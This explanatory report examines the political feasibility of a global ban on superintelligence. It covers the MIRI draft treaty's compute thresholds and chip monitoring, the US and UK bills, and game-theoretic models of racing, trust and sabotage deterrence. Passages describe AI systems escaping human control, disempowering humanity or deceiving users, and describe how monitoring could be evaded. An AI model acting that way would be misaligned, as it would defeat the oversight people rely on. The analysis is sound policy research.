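# Political feasibility of a global ban on superintelligence

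## What would a superintelligence ban forbid, and who proposes one?

Superintelligence is AI that would far exceed human ability in nearly all intellectual work, from mathematics and programming to persuasion and military planning. It would be more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual term for AI that does about as well as a person at all kinds of tasks. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) still described both as theoretical in September 2026. But that same month, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said his company's new model, Astra, could be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

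A ban would make it illegal to develop superintelligence, either permanently or until stated conditions are met. Campaign groups and many AI scientists want one, and legislators in the US Congress and the UK Parliament have introduced bills since September 2026. Their main worry is loss of control, meaning that people could no longer correct an AI system or shut it down. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat and one of those legislators, speaks of AI so powerful that "it goes beyond human capabilities to control it or turn it off", in remarks transcribed in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*.

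### Why prohibit it at all?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning at length. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organisation that regards superintelligence built with current methods as a likely cause of human extinction. They argue that developers don't understand the systems they make well enough to control their goals. An automated training process adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well. No one can tell from the weights why the system made a particular choice or how it will act in conditions unlike its training, so no one can write a goal into them by hand either. Meanwhile, the systems are getting better at pursuing goals over long tasks, and progress could speed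 up sharply once they can do AI research themselves. The researchers expect developers to reach superintelligence before they learn how to give it safe aims. A system with the wrong aims might then destroy humanity deliberately, for instance to stop people from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

Scher and colleagues cite expert opinion that is milder than their own view. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Their argument doesn't require most experts to see that much risk, because they hold that even a 10% chance of extinction is intolerable, given that the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely.

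Someone could accept all of that and still prefer a milder remedy. A pause would stop the most advanced development for a time, while pacing would slow development without stopping it. Ordinary safety regulation sets conditions, such as tests, licences or a working off switch, without ruling out superintelligence. One example is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Republican and Democratic lawmakers co-sponsored in July 2026. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, according to the Turkish news site Mynet (*Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*). A company could fully comply with such a rule and still build a superintelligence, which a ban would forbid however careful the company was.

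When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for pacing in September 2026, Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, replied in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that merely slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". That seems too strong, even compared with what other supporters of a ban say. Scher and colleagues concede that a halt of only five years might cut the risk substantially compared with the present race. They want a longer halt because nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, and five years may not be enough. Slowing down could also reduce the risk if researchers used the time well, but pacing sets no point at which development must stop if they fail to solve the problem.

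### A one-sentence demand and a draft treaty

The best-known call for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The one-sentence statement, printed in full in the institute's *prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in".

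The paragraph above the sentence, which the blogger Zvi reproduces in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A system that beat every human at science and programming but remained poor at, say, negotiation would arguably fall short of this definition.

Tens of thousands of people had signed by late 2025. Prince Harry was one of them, and Miotti lists others from across the US political spectrum: Steve Bannon, once an adviser to Donald Trump; Susan Rice, national security adviser to Barack Obama; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The signatories are probably this varied partly because the text leaves out so much. It doesn't specify who would decide whether a consensus exists, what share of scientists would make one, or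 whether the public in question is one country's or the world's. It also doesn't identify a company, a chip or an experiment that would have to stop. A politician therefore risks rather little by signing, and a signature is weak evidence of support for any particular treaty.

Scher and colleagues published their draft agreement a month later, in November 2025, to show what the Statement's prohibition could look like in practice. They define superintelligence much as the Statement does, as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", but their operative limits are based on the number of arithmetic operations performed rather than on intelligence.

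Training an AI system takes an enormous number of elementary calculations, or floating-point operations, and the total is a rough guide to how capable the result will be. A legal limit stated in these terms is a compute threshold. The MIRI draft has two:

- Above 10²⁴ operations (a one followed by 24 zeros), no one may carry out a new training run.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs approval from the coalition's authorities, who monitor the run. Below 10²² there are no duties.

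To enforce these thresholds, the parties would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and keep any group of chips exceeding the equivalent of 16 H100s in monitored facilities. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform around 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, 16 would need roughly four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but only about two weeks to reach 10²². The chip limit would therefore seriously hinder a hidden run of the forbidden size, but do little to prevent an unapproved run at the bottom of the monitored band.

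The draft also restricts research, which its authors admit is controversial and "normally a bad idea". They argue that a limit on computing alone would become less effective over time because algorithms improve. On the estimate they use, the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by about two-thirds each year. The restrictions would cover research that leads towards more capable general systems or that could defeat the monitoring. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Self-driving cars and other narrow-purpose systems would be explicitly exempt, and people could keep using existing AI models.

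The United States and China would run all this through an Executive Council, which other states with significant influence in AI might later join. Against outsiders and violators, the coalition would begin with export controls, diplomacy and sanctions, and could go as far as disrupting a project by other means. Restrictions would last until the danger had passed, "potentially decades". The suggested tests for this are years of demonstrated success on alignment (the problem of giving AI systems the aims their makers intend), an established consensus that the methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a single, globally monitored development project. Leaders could add other conditions, for example on unemployment or the concentration of power. The suggested tests are far more demanding than the Statement's first condition, but they do not include its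 second, public buy-in.

### The two bills

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence is running and has made its safety rules.

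The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the first summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, defined it as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. By 23 September, the definition was AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", according to the release reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover any system capable enough to disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

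According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026), the bill would forbid people to develop, deploy, acquire or distribute superintelligent systems. Individuals, including company decision-makers who recklessly break the law, could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate, which the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty". Developers of advanced AI short of superintelligence would have to submit plans before starting work and obtain approval before release. The department could order a dangerous system to be taken off the internet, altered or disabled.

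Another provision may matter more in the near term. Roll Call reports that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. In 2025, Scher and colleagues already described models that lied to their users despite their developers' best efforts. Read broadly, the deception test could cover products that millions of people use. Casar says that the bill would not pause all AI, so he presumably intends a narrower reading, but much would depend on how the new department interpreted the test.

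The bill would also make it US policy to seek agreements that prevent superintelligence everywhere, and the new department would have to work with the State Department on them, but the bill cannot oblige China or any other country to agree. It was still in committee when Tom's Guide described it, and Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report, described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

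The British bill came first by two weeks. Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, brought it to the House of Commons on 8 September as a ten-minute rule motion, which lets a backbencher introduce a bill with a short speech. UK Parliament (2026) lists the motion under "Artificial superintelligence". Such bills seldom become law, and according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, this one is unlikely to progress beyond the second reading listed for 13 November. ControlAI wrote the text with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

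Sobel's bill defines a superintelligence by the threat it poses rather than by how intelligent it is. The wording quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes an AI system that can seriously damage UK security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft published before the bill's introduction, lists those authorities as the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. A system could therefore qualify through hacking alone, even if it were mediocre at everything else.

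That draft covers work done long before a superintelligence exists. Clause 7 makes it an offence to develop a superintelligence, or help develop one, intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk. Helping includes any activity designed to materially improve a "precursor skill", and ministers would have to list four of these: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. Each counts only where the system can do it without meaningful human direction. It is no defence that the work was meant to be beneficial or that the company was following a voluntary safety code. Clause 14 separately prohibits work on automated AI research. This would seem to cover a project that lets AI systems choose and run their own experiments without a person approving each material stage, but not an engineer who instructs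 an AI to write code.

The maximum sentence for an individual is life imprisonment. A company would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and on conviction the court would have to order the model's weights forfeited and, in nearly all cases, destroyed. These parts also bind the Crown, so a government laboratory would not be exempt. The clauses on computing power are lighter. Ministers must designate it as a "precursor resource", and the main suppliers must keep records of their customers, but the draft sets no numerical limit.

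### Where each proposal draws the line

| Proposal | What counts as superintelligence | What it restricts short of that | When the ban ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Nothing specific | After scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in |
| MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues (November 2025) | AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks | New training above 10²⁴ operations; unapproved training above 10²²; some AI research; large groups of chips outside monitored sites | When the danger has passed, possibly after decades |
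| Sanders–Casar bill, as announced on 3 September 2026 | AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could disempower humanity | Advanced AI development, until a regulator has made rules | Never; only the pause is temporary |
| Sanders–Casar bill, as introduced on 23 September 2026 | AI that exceeds humans across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | The same pause, and systems with "precursor characteristics" | Never; only the pause is temporary |
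| Sobel bill (September 2026), details from ControlAI's draft | AI that can seriously damage UK security by overcoming the state's authorities | Material improvement of listed skills; automated AI research | No end date in the prohibition clauses |

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on the day OpenAI released Astra, which Brockman said might qualify as AGI. If he was right, Astra might also "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and the first version of the bill's definition could have outlawed it on the day of its launch. The later version requires a system to exceed people in most domains, which gives OpenAI much more room to argue that Astra is not covered. Neither version settles how to establish that a system meets the definition, including which domains count and whether the comparison is with an average person or the best specialist. A regulator could test a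 system only after training, when a dangerous system would already exist, and Scher and colleagues say that the field has no reliable way to predict when a dangerous capability will emerge.

A compute threshold avoids this difficulty, because developers know roughly how many operations a training run will take before they start it. But it also covers models that nobody would call superintelligent. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Both were already public when the draft treaty appeared, and both exceed its limit. People could keep using them, but nobody could train another model with that much compute. Raising the limit to 10²⁵ would allow those two but still cover the largest commercial models of 2025. A limit high enough to allow every product on sale would also permit training runs that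 the treaty's drafters consider reckless. S. 2938, a 2025 US Senate bill that would have the government evaluate advanced AI, applies to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Congress Docket's summary.

So a politician can support a capability definition without offending particular companies, because none can be sure it is covered, while one who supports a threshold has to explain to particular firms why their next model is illegal. This partly explains why the broadest coalition formed around the vaguest text. Vague wording can also mislead anyone counting supporters. Sobel belongs to a group of more than 125 parliamentarians who recognise superintelligence as a security threat and back ControlAI's call for "binding regulations on the most powerful AI". Such regulations might mean a ban or something closer to a licence.

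### "SI" in the White House's sense

In the United States, the president also complicates the debate by using "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. In the week that Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word artificial "makes it sound fake", Roll Call reported. His administration uses SI, for "super intelligence", to mean AI, including the kind already on people's phones.

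Official statements have become easy to misread as a result. "Whoever wins SI, whoever wins superintelligence wins," Trump said that Tuesday. If he meant the word in its ordinary sense, he was setting out to build what the bills would prohibit, but in his own sense he was repeating his longstanding position about staying ahead of China in AI. In the next day's release, Casar complained that Trump "says he wants to encourage" superintelligence. If Casar meant that speech, the remark about SI doesn't support his claim, though Trump may have no objection to superintelligence in the strict sense and was certainly hostile to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

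A government can promise to make AI safe, or agree to discuss AI with a rival, without accepting any limit on superintelligence. The promise might concern fraud by chatbots, for example.

### What political feasibility means

Political feasibility is the chance that the governments essential to a ban would adopt it and keep to it, given their interests and domestic politics. This is separate from whether a ban would be wise.

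A ban would first need the consent of more than one government. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if the United States and China both stopped but others continued, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. Sanders and Casar's domestic prohibition would therefore gain only a little time unless the negotiations it orders succeeded. Casar acknowledges that people in the technology industry and elsewhere object to a mandatory American pause for this reason.

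Governments that agree to a limit then have to make it law. A president can agree to one that the legislature refuses to enact, or enacts with exemptions for the firms it most needs to cover. Definitions also become a problem again at this stage, because wording loose enough for a summit communiqué is too vague to support a prison sentence.

The last requirement is that the ban endures. The American bill's "permanent" ban has no expiry date, but any later Congress could repeal it. If a ban can be lifted once certain conditions are met, companies and ministries that want to resume will have strong reason to claim that they have been met. Scher and colleagues raise a harder case, in which leaders suspect a secret project elsewhere and may have to weigh the danger that it succeeds against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building a superintelligence themselves.

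## When would a great power gain from accepting a ban?

Supporters and opponents of a ban both appeal to national interest. In a 2026 article for the online magazine Persuasion, Miotti wrote that no country gains from anyone, "including itself", building superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Either could be right, depending on how likely superintelligence is to escape control, how much a state would lose by coming second, and what it expects its rival to do.

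A simple game shows how these fit together. Two states could each build superintelligence, and each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race or to stop. Stopping means accepting a ban and complying with it. The payoffs are illustrative, because nobody has measured how much a government would value being the only one with superintelligence. Different payoffs would change every percentage below.

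- A state that builds superintelligence alone gets 100, and the state that stopped gets −60.
- If both race, each has an even chance of winning, which averages out at 20.
- If both stop, each gets 0.
- If anyone builds, there is a probability p that humans lose control, and both states then get −1,000 instead.

Racing alone is therefore worth 100 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p on average, which simplifies to 100 − 1,100p. The same sum gives 20 − 1,020p when both race, and −60 − 940p for a state that stops while its rival races. At four levels of risk, one state's average payoffs are:

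| Risk p | Race while rival stops | Both race | Both stop | Stop while rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 10 | 0 | −69 |
| 5% | 45 | −31 | 0 | −107 |
| 10% | −10 | −82 | 0 | −154 |
| 20% | −120 | −184 | 0 | −248 |

### From a race to a trust problem

When the risk, p, is below about 2%, both states would rather race each other than stop together, because 20 − 1,020p is above zero. Neither would gain from agreeing to a ban, even if they trusted each other completely.

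Between about 2% and 9%, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. At 5%, each state loses 31 if both race and nothing if both stop, so both would prefer the ban. But a state that expects its rival to comply can gain 45 by racing, and one that expects its rival to cheat would lose 31 by racing and 107 by complying. Both would therefore race, and a ban that relied on goodwill would collapse.

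When p is above about 9%, 100 − 1,100p is negative, so even winning alone is not worth the risk. Neither state would break the ban if it were sure that the other was keeping it. The agreement can still fail if either state fears that the other will race, because a state that expects its rival to race does better by racing too, even when p is 20%. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, in which both states stop or both race, and both states prefer the first.

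*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a philosophy teacher's 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, analyzes almost the same game and gives a general rule for the upper boundary: the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the harm of catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the boundary is 10%; if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. The post partly replies to a commentator, Hunter Ash, who had claimed that a deal would require a risk "well north of 50%". By this rule, the claim is true only if winning is at least as good as catastrophe is bad.

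Some leaders might see it that way. One reader of the post pointed out that, for an individual in power, superintelligence could mean the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. Roussel and colleagues raise a more ordinary version of the problem. Their model treats each country as a single rational player, but an American president also has to think about elections, and what wins elections may not serve the country in the long run.

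### How much trust is enough?

Above 9%, whether a state should stop depends on how confident it is that its rival will comply. At a risk of 10%, stopping is 10 points better than racing if the rival complies (0 rather than −10) but 72 points worse if the rival cheats (−154 rather than −82). A state should therefore stop only if it thinks compliance is at least 7.2 times as likely as cheating, which means being about 88% confident that the rival will comply. At a risk of 20%, stopping gains 120 points if the rival complies and loses 64 if it cheats, so the state needs to be only about 35% confident. In general, the confidence needed is 80(1 − p) ÷ (1,020p − 20), where p is the risk.

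So a ban that looks hopeless to a government that puts the risk at 10% could look quite safe to one that puts it at 20%, even if both have the same inspectors and the same rival. Whether monitoring could deliver either level of confidence is a separate, largely technical question.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more optimistic about trust in *The Manhattan Trap*. They start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and care above all about survival. They argue that a race is extremely dangerous for the racers on those assumptions. A rival facing permanent defeat might attack first. A system able to overpower any army could also overpower its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have as decisive an advantage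 over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, which might end American democracy. They conclude that both powers would prefer to hold back and that the main obstacle is a lack of trust.

Their example payoffs, read in the way that fits their argument, are 10 to each state if both hold back, 2 for racing against a state that holds back, 1 if both race, and 0 for holding back alone. With these numbers, 11% confidence would be enough. They also argue that the confidence needed falls as the gap between the joint stop and the joint race widens, so checks could be "far from perfect". That is true if the gap widens because superintelligence is riskier, but not if it widens because losing is worse. Suppose the loser's payoff falls from −60 to −300 and the risk stays at 10%. The payoff to each state from a joint race then falls from −82 to −190, but the confidence needed rises from 88% to about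 95%.

Their worked example shows the same thing. The United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling the superintelligence it is about to build, and a 10% chance of destroying humanity. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, and regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. The United States builds because the 10% risk of extinction is lower than the 20% risk of Chinese dominance, even though it is 80% confident that China would hold back. In the game above, if losing is as bad as catastrophe, a state facing a 10% risk from building would need to be about 98% confident of its rival's restraint to hold back itself.

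Such a ranking is plausible. During the Cold War, some Americans said "Better dead than Red", and the strategists Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that the same attitude could lead officials to "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

On the other hand, winning might be less decisive than the racers suppose. One reason to fear coming second is that a superintelligence might end the threat of nuclear retaliation by finding an enemy's missile submarines or building a perfect missile shield. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), thinks countermeasures could thwart such attempts. If that halves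 both the prize and the loss, to 50 and −30, sole victory stops being worth the gamble at a risk of about 5% rather than 9%. At a 10% risk, the confidence needed drops to about 40%. If nuclear deterrents survived, a ban would therefore be considerably easier to agree, even if nobody changed their view of the danger from AI itself.

Trust is also hard to build because of what the political scientist Robert Jervis called the security dilemma in 1978. A state arms to protect itself, its neighbour feels threatened and arms in turn, and both end up less secure, though neither meant to attack. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) note in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that this is worst when weapons for attack and defence look alike. AI data centres have this problem because one built for hospitals, cyber defence or an attempt at superintelligence would look much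 the same from a satellite. If the rival's confidence slips from 90% to 80%, at a risk of 10%, it should start racing, which will confirm the first state's own suspicions.

Katzke and Futerman think this is less of a problem for superintelligence than for military AI generally, because a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres and would be easy to notice. They concede that this could change if developers learned to train such a system on far fewer chips, or on chips scattered across different sites.

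### When racing adds to the danger

The assumption so far has been that the risk is the same whether one state builds superintelligence or two compete to build it. This probably understates the risk of racing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows why, using a model that much of the later work builds on. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's chosen safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team also has a level of enmity towards the others. At the maximum, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

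Teams in this model cut precautions to get ahead, and more so when they dislike each other. The researchers were surprised that information can increase the risk of disaster. For two bitter enemies whose capability can range from 0 to 2, the formulas give no risk if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The risk is 33% if each knows only its own capability, and 42% if each also knows the other's, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has a strong incentive to sacrifice safety. Halving the enmity cuts that 42% to about 23%.

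A ban depends on states knowing more about each other, but this result doesn't imply that knowing whether a rival is building at all would do harm. It concerns rivals who know how far ahead or behind they are, in a model where teams can't choose to stop. Some team always builds superintelligence, and only the level of care varies. Monitoring could still make matters worse if it revealed how close a rival was to success and the ban later broke down.

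Rendall and colleagues give other reasons to expect racing to raise the risk. Racing leaves less time and money for safety research, makes it harder for the two powers to share what they learn, and encourages secrecy, which limits public debate. The risk also grows with the number of projects. If two projects each build a superintelligence, and each system has an independent 10% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 19%.

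Suppose the risk is 10% if one state builds and 20% if both do. A state whose rival stops gets 0 by stopping and −10 by racing. A state whose rival races gets −154 by stopping and −184 by racing. Stopping is now better whatever the rival does, so it no longer depends on trust. If the single-builder risk stays at 10%, this holds whenever the risk from a two-way race is above about 17%. A state that stopped alone would still have good reason to want a ban, since it would get −154 if its rival raced and 0 if both stopped.

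This is the strongest case for Miotti's claim about national interest, but it depends on both parts of the assumption. If the risk is only 5% with one builder and 15% with two, a state still does better to stop when its rival races (−107 rather than −133), but it does better to race when its rival stops, for a payoff of 45. This is a game of chicken, in which each state tries to convince the other that it will keep racing. If one stops, the other is free to build.

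The result also depends on whether a second system could do harm. The LessWrong post assumes that the first superintelligence prevails over any later one, so only the winner's safety matters. Its author acknowledges that if a loser's uncontrolled system could also cause a catastrophe, then over a range of high risks, stopping could be best regardless.

Other models give broadly similar results. Abraham and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, assume that exactly one of two countries will develop AGI, and let each choose between a normal pace and a faster, less careful one. They find that cooperation becomes more stable once leaders think the costs exceed the advantage of being first, although both countries may still accelerate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, finds that adding cumulative existential risks could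 create conditions for cooperation. The models produce cooperation when the modeller assumes a large enough shared loss. They can help identify what a government would have to believe to cooperate, but their agreement is not evidence that any government believes it.

### Promises that have to last

The game is played once, whereas a ban would have to hold for years. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asks why states fight when some bargain would have left both better off. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a state may be unable to make a believable promise because others can see it will later want to break it. A rising power might sincerely offer to leave its neighbour alone, but the neighbour has to consider whether it will still keep that promise in ten years.

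Progress in safety research could create a version of this problem for a ban on superintelligence. Suppose both states join when the risk of catastrophe is 10%, and safety research then lowers it to 5%. Both would still prefer a continued ban to a race, but they would be back in the prisoner's dilemma, where each could gain 45 by breaking out alone. The ban would therefore be under the most strain after the research it was meant to allow time for had partly succeeded, and a state that foresaw this might hesitate to join.

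The two powers could avoid this by agreeing in advance who may build superintelligence when the ban ends, for example the single monitored project in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. If both powers shared in the result, neither would need to fear the other winning. But each would have to trust whoever ran the project, which might be as hard as trusting a rival.

The usual penalty for cheating on an arms treaty is that the other side starts arming too. That works if the cheater gains little before it is found out, but it works badly if the first superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage, because the other side may have no later chance to retaliate. Katzke and Futerman accept that no realistic pledge could outweigh a threat to a state's survival, and they propose early detection instead. A state has little to gain by starting a superintelligence project if it expects its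 rival to notice and respond in kind, even though checks don't change the payoffs.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that superpowers could restrain each other without trust. A superpower would disable a rival's project before it produced a superintelligence, because the system would threaten that superpower's survival whether the rival kept control of it or lost it. Each side knows this about the other, so neither tries to build one. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. In their view, an American crash programme to build superintelligence would typically end in "extreme escalation".

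In the game, a credible threat of sabotage makes racing alone less valuable. At a risk of 5%, breaking out is worth 45. If the rival can stop half of all attempts before they finish, that falls to 22.5, and breaking out isn't worthwhile if the expected loss from conflict is greater than that. The threat could sustain a ban in the range where goodwill isn't enough. It could also restrain a leader who thought the risk of losing control was close to zero, if he took the threat seriously. MAIM isn't itself a ban, since nobody has agreed to anything, but a treaty could use the same threat as a last resort, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does.

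Critics doubt that the threat would be believed, or that it would stay limited to sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that any such attack risks military escalation. If companies made their projects very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only missiles would remain as a deterrent, "resulting in a dangerously unstable situation". Better security at AI companies, though desirable for many other reasons, would make this form of deterrence more dangerous.

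Rendall and colleagues question whether cyberattacks would work, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. An attack is easiest to justify once a project is clearly far ahead, when it may be too late, and hardest to justify early on, when a smaller intervention might still work. They don't rule out war, however. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept a shift in the balance of power that it thought intolerable.

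A state that can steal a rival's research may simply keep pace with it, while a state that can't has more reason to attack, according to Katzke and Futerman. They cite a war game in which countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader. Players in a war game don't suffer the consequences of their mistakes, so this is weak evidence of what governments would do. But together these objections suggest that the threat of sabotage would work better as a penalty within an agreement than as a replacement for one. The agreement would specify warning signs and some way to check suspicions.

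### Why a leader and a follower value a freeze differently

Suppose now that the two states are unequal, and one has an 80% chance of winning a race. If superintelligence carried no risk, the leader would expect to gain 68 from racing and the follower would expect to lose 28. The follower would therefore prefer a joint stop to a race even if superintelligence were safe, while the leader would agree to stop only if the risk exceeded about 6%. At a risk of 10%, the leader would need to be about 92% confident that the follower would comply, while the follower would need only about 74% confidence in the leader.

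Roussel and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, pausing is completely safe and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Suppose the leader has a 90% chance of winning, the winner takes everything, and the states know fairly well what building superintelligence would require. By the paper's formulas, the leader should pause, even if the follower races, once catastrophe is about as bad as winning is good. The follower should keep racing against a paused leader until catastrophe is about 3.7 times as bad as winning is good. Between these two thresholds, the leader pauses and the follower tries to overtake it, which the researchers call Subversion.

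The difference arises because a state that pauses in Roussel and colleagues' model can still win, although they describe their subject as a moratorium. The pausing state takes "maximum safety" precautions, and one side or the other eventually gets superintelligence. If both pause, the leader keeps its 90% chance of winning, without the danger. Even if it pauses alone, it has a 67% chance. A ban under which nobody builds superintelligence would remove that chance. The model therefore fits a temporary halt after which development resumes from the same positions, and is little help in assessing the permanent prohibition in the Sanders–Casar bill. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence, though neither fact affects the model's algebra.

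Which state resists a ban could depend on how the ban ends. A permanent ban hurts the leader more, because the leader gives up a race it expected to win. A temporary freeze that preserves the ranking may hurt the follower more, because the follower would be agreeing to come second when the race resumes. If the freeze gave the follower time to build chip factories and train researchers, the follower would worry less and the leader more. Treaty drafters can adjust some of this, for example by deciding which existing systems each side may keep using, but no set of terms is likely to look equally fair to both.

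Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race for the sake of safety, because a comfortable lead would give it time to slow down at the critical moment and solve the control problem. In the game, a leader that could use its lead to cut its own risk from 10% to 5% would gain 45 by racing against a state that had stopped, so it would have no reason to stop too. If Aschenbrenner is right, a comfortable lead makes a ban less attractive to the leader.

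But the American lead may be too short. Scher and colleagues estimated it at about six months, and a government that spends that time on safety has to be sure it will be enough. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan depends on China not attacking before the Americans finish, and on Washington using its lead for safety, in which they see little interest from the Trump administration. It also depends on whoever controls the system at home giving up the power it confers.

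### The dispute over risk

Nearly everything above depends on p, and nobody knows what p is. Leaders' incentives depend on their own estimates of it. A president who puts the risk at 1% will prefer the race, and one who puts it at 20% has reason to want a ban, whatever the true risk is.

The 15% is Roussel and colleagues' own estimate, based on surveys of AI researchers. They acknowledge serious uncertainty about the models behind such studies. Rendall and colleagues quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it "hard to be extremely confident" either that AI systems seeking power pose a large existential risk or that they pose none. A reasonable person could put the probability well below 2% or far above 20%. Any estimate in that range is hard to refute, and the range includes every version of the game.

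A reply to Miotti, also published in Persuasion, makes the sceptical case. It calls runaway AI "a persistent trope of science fiction" and argues that intelligence isn't one measurable quantity, so there is no clear point at which machines overtake people. It also argues that programs have written other programs since the first compilers, that almost every process of improvement eventually levels off, and that such systems wouldn't spontaneously acquire goals of their own. On this view, a ban would give up real protection to avoid an imaginary danger. AI might help someone design a deadly virus, but it might also help produce a vaccine against every such virus, and it could help with asteroids, climate change or the collapse of food supplies.

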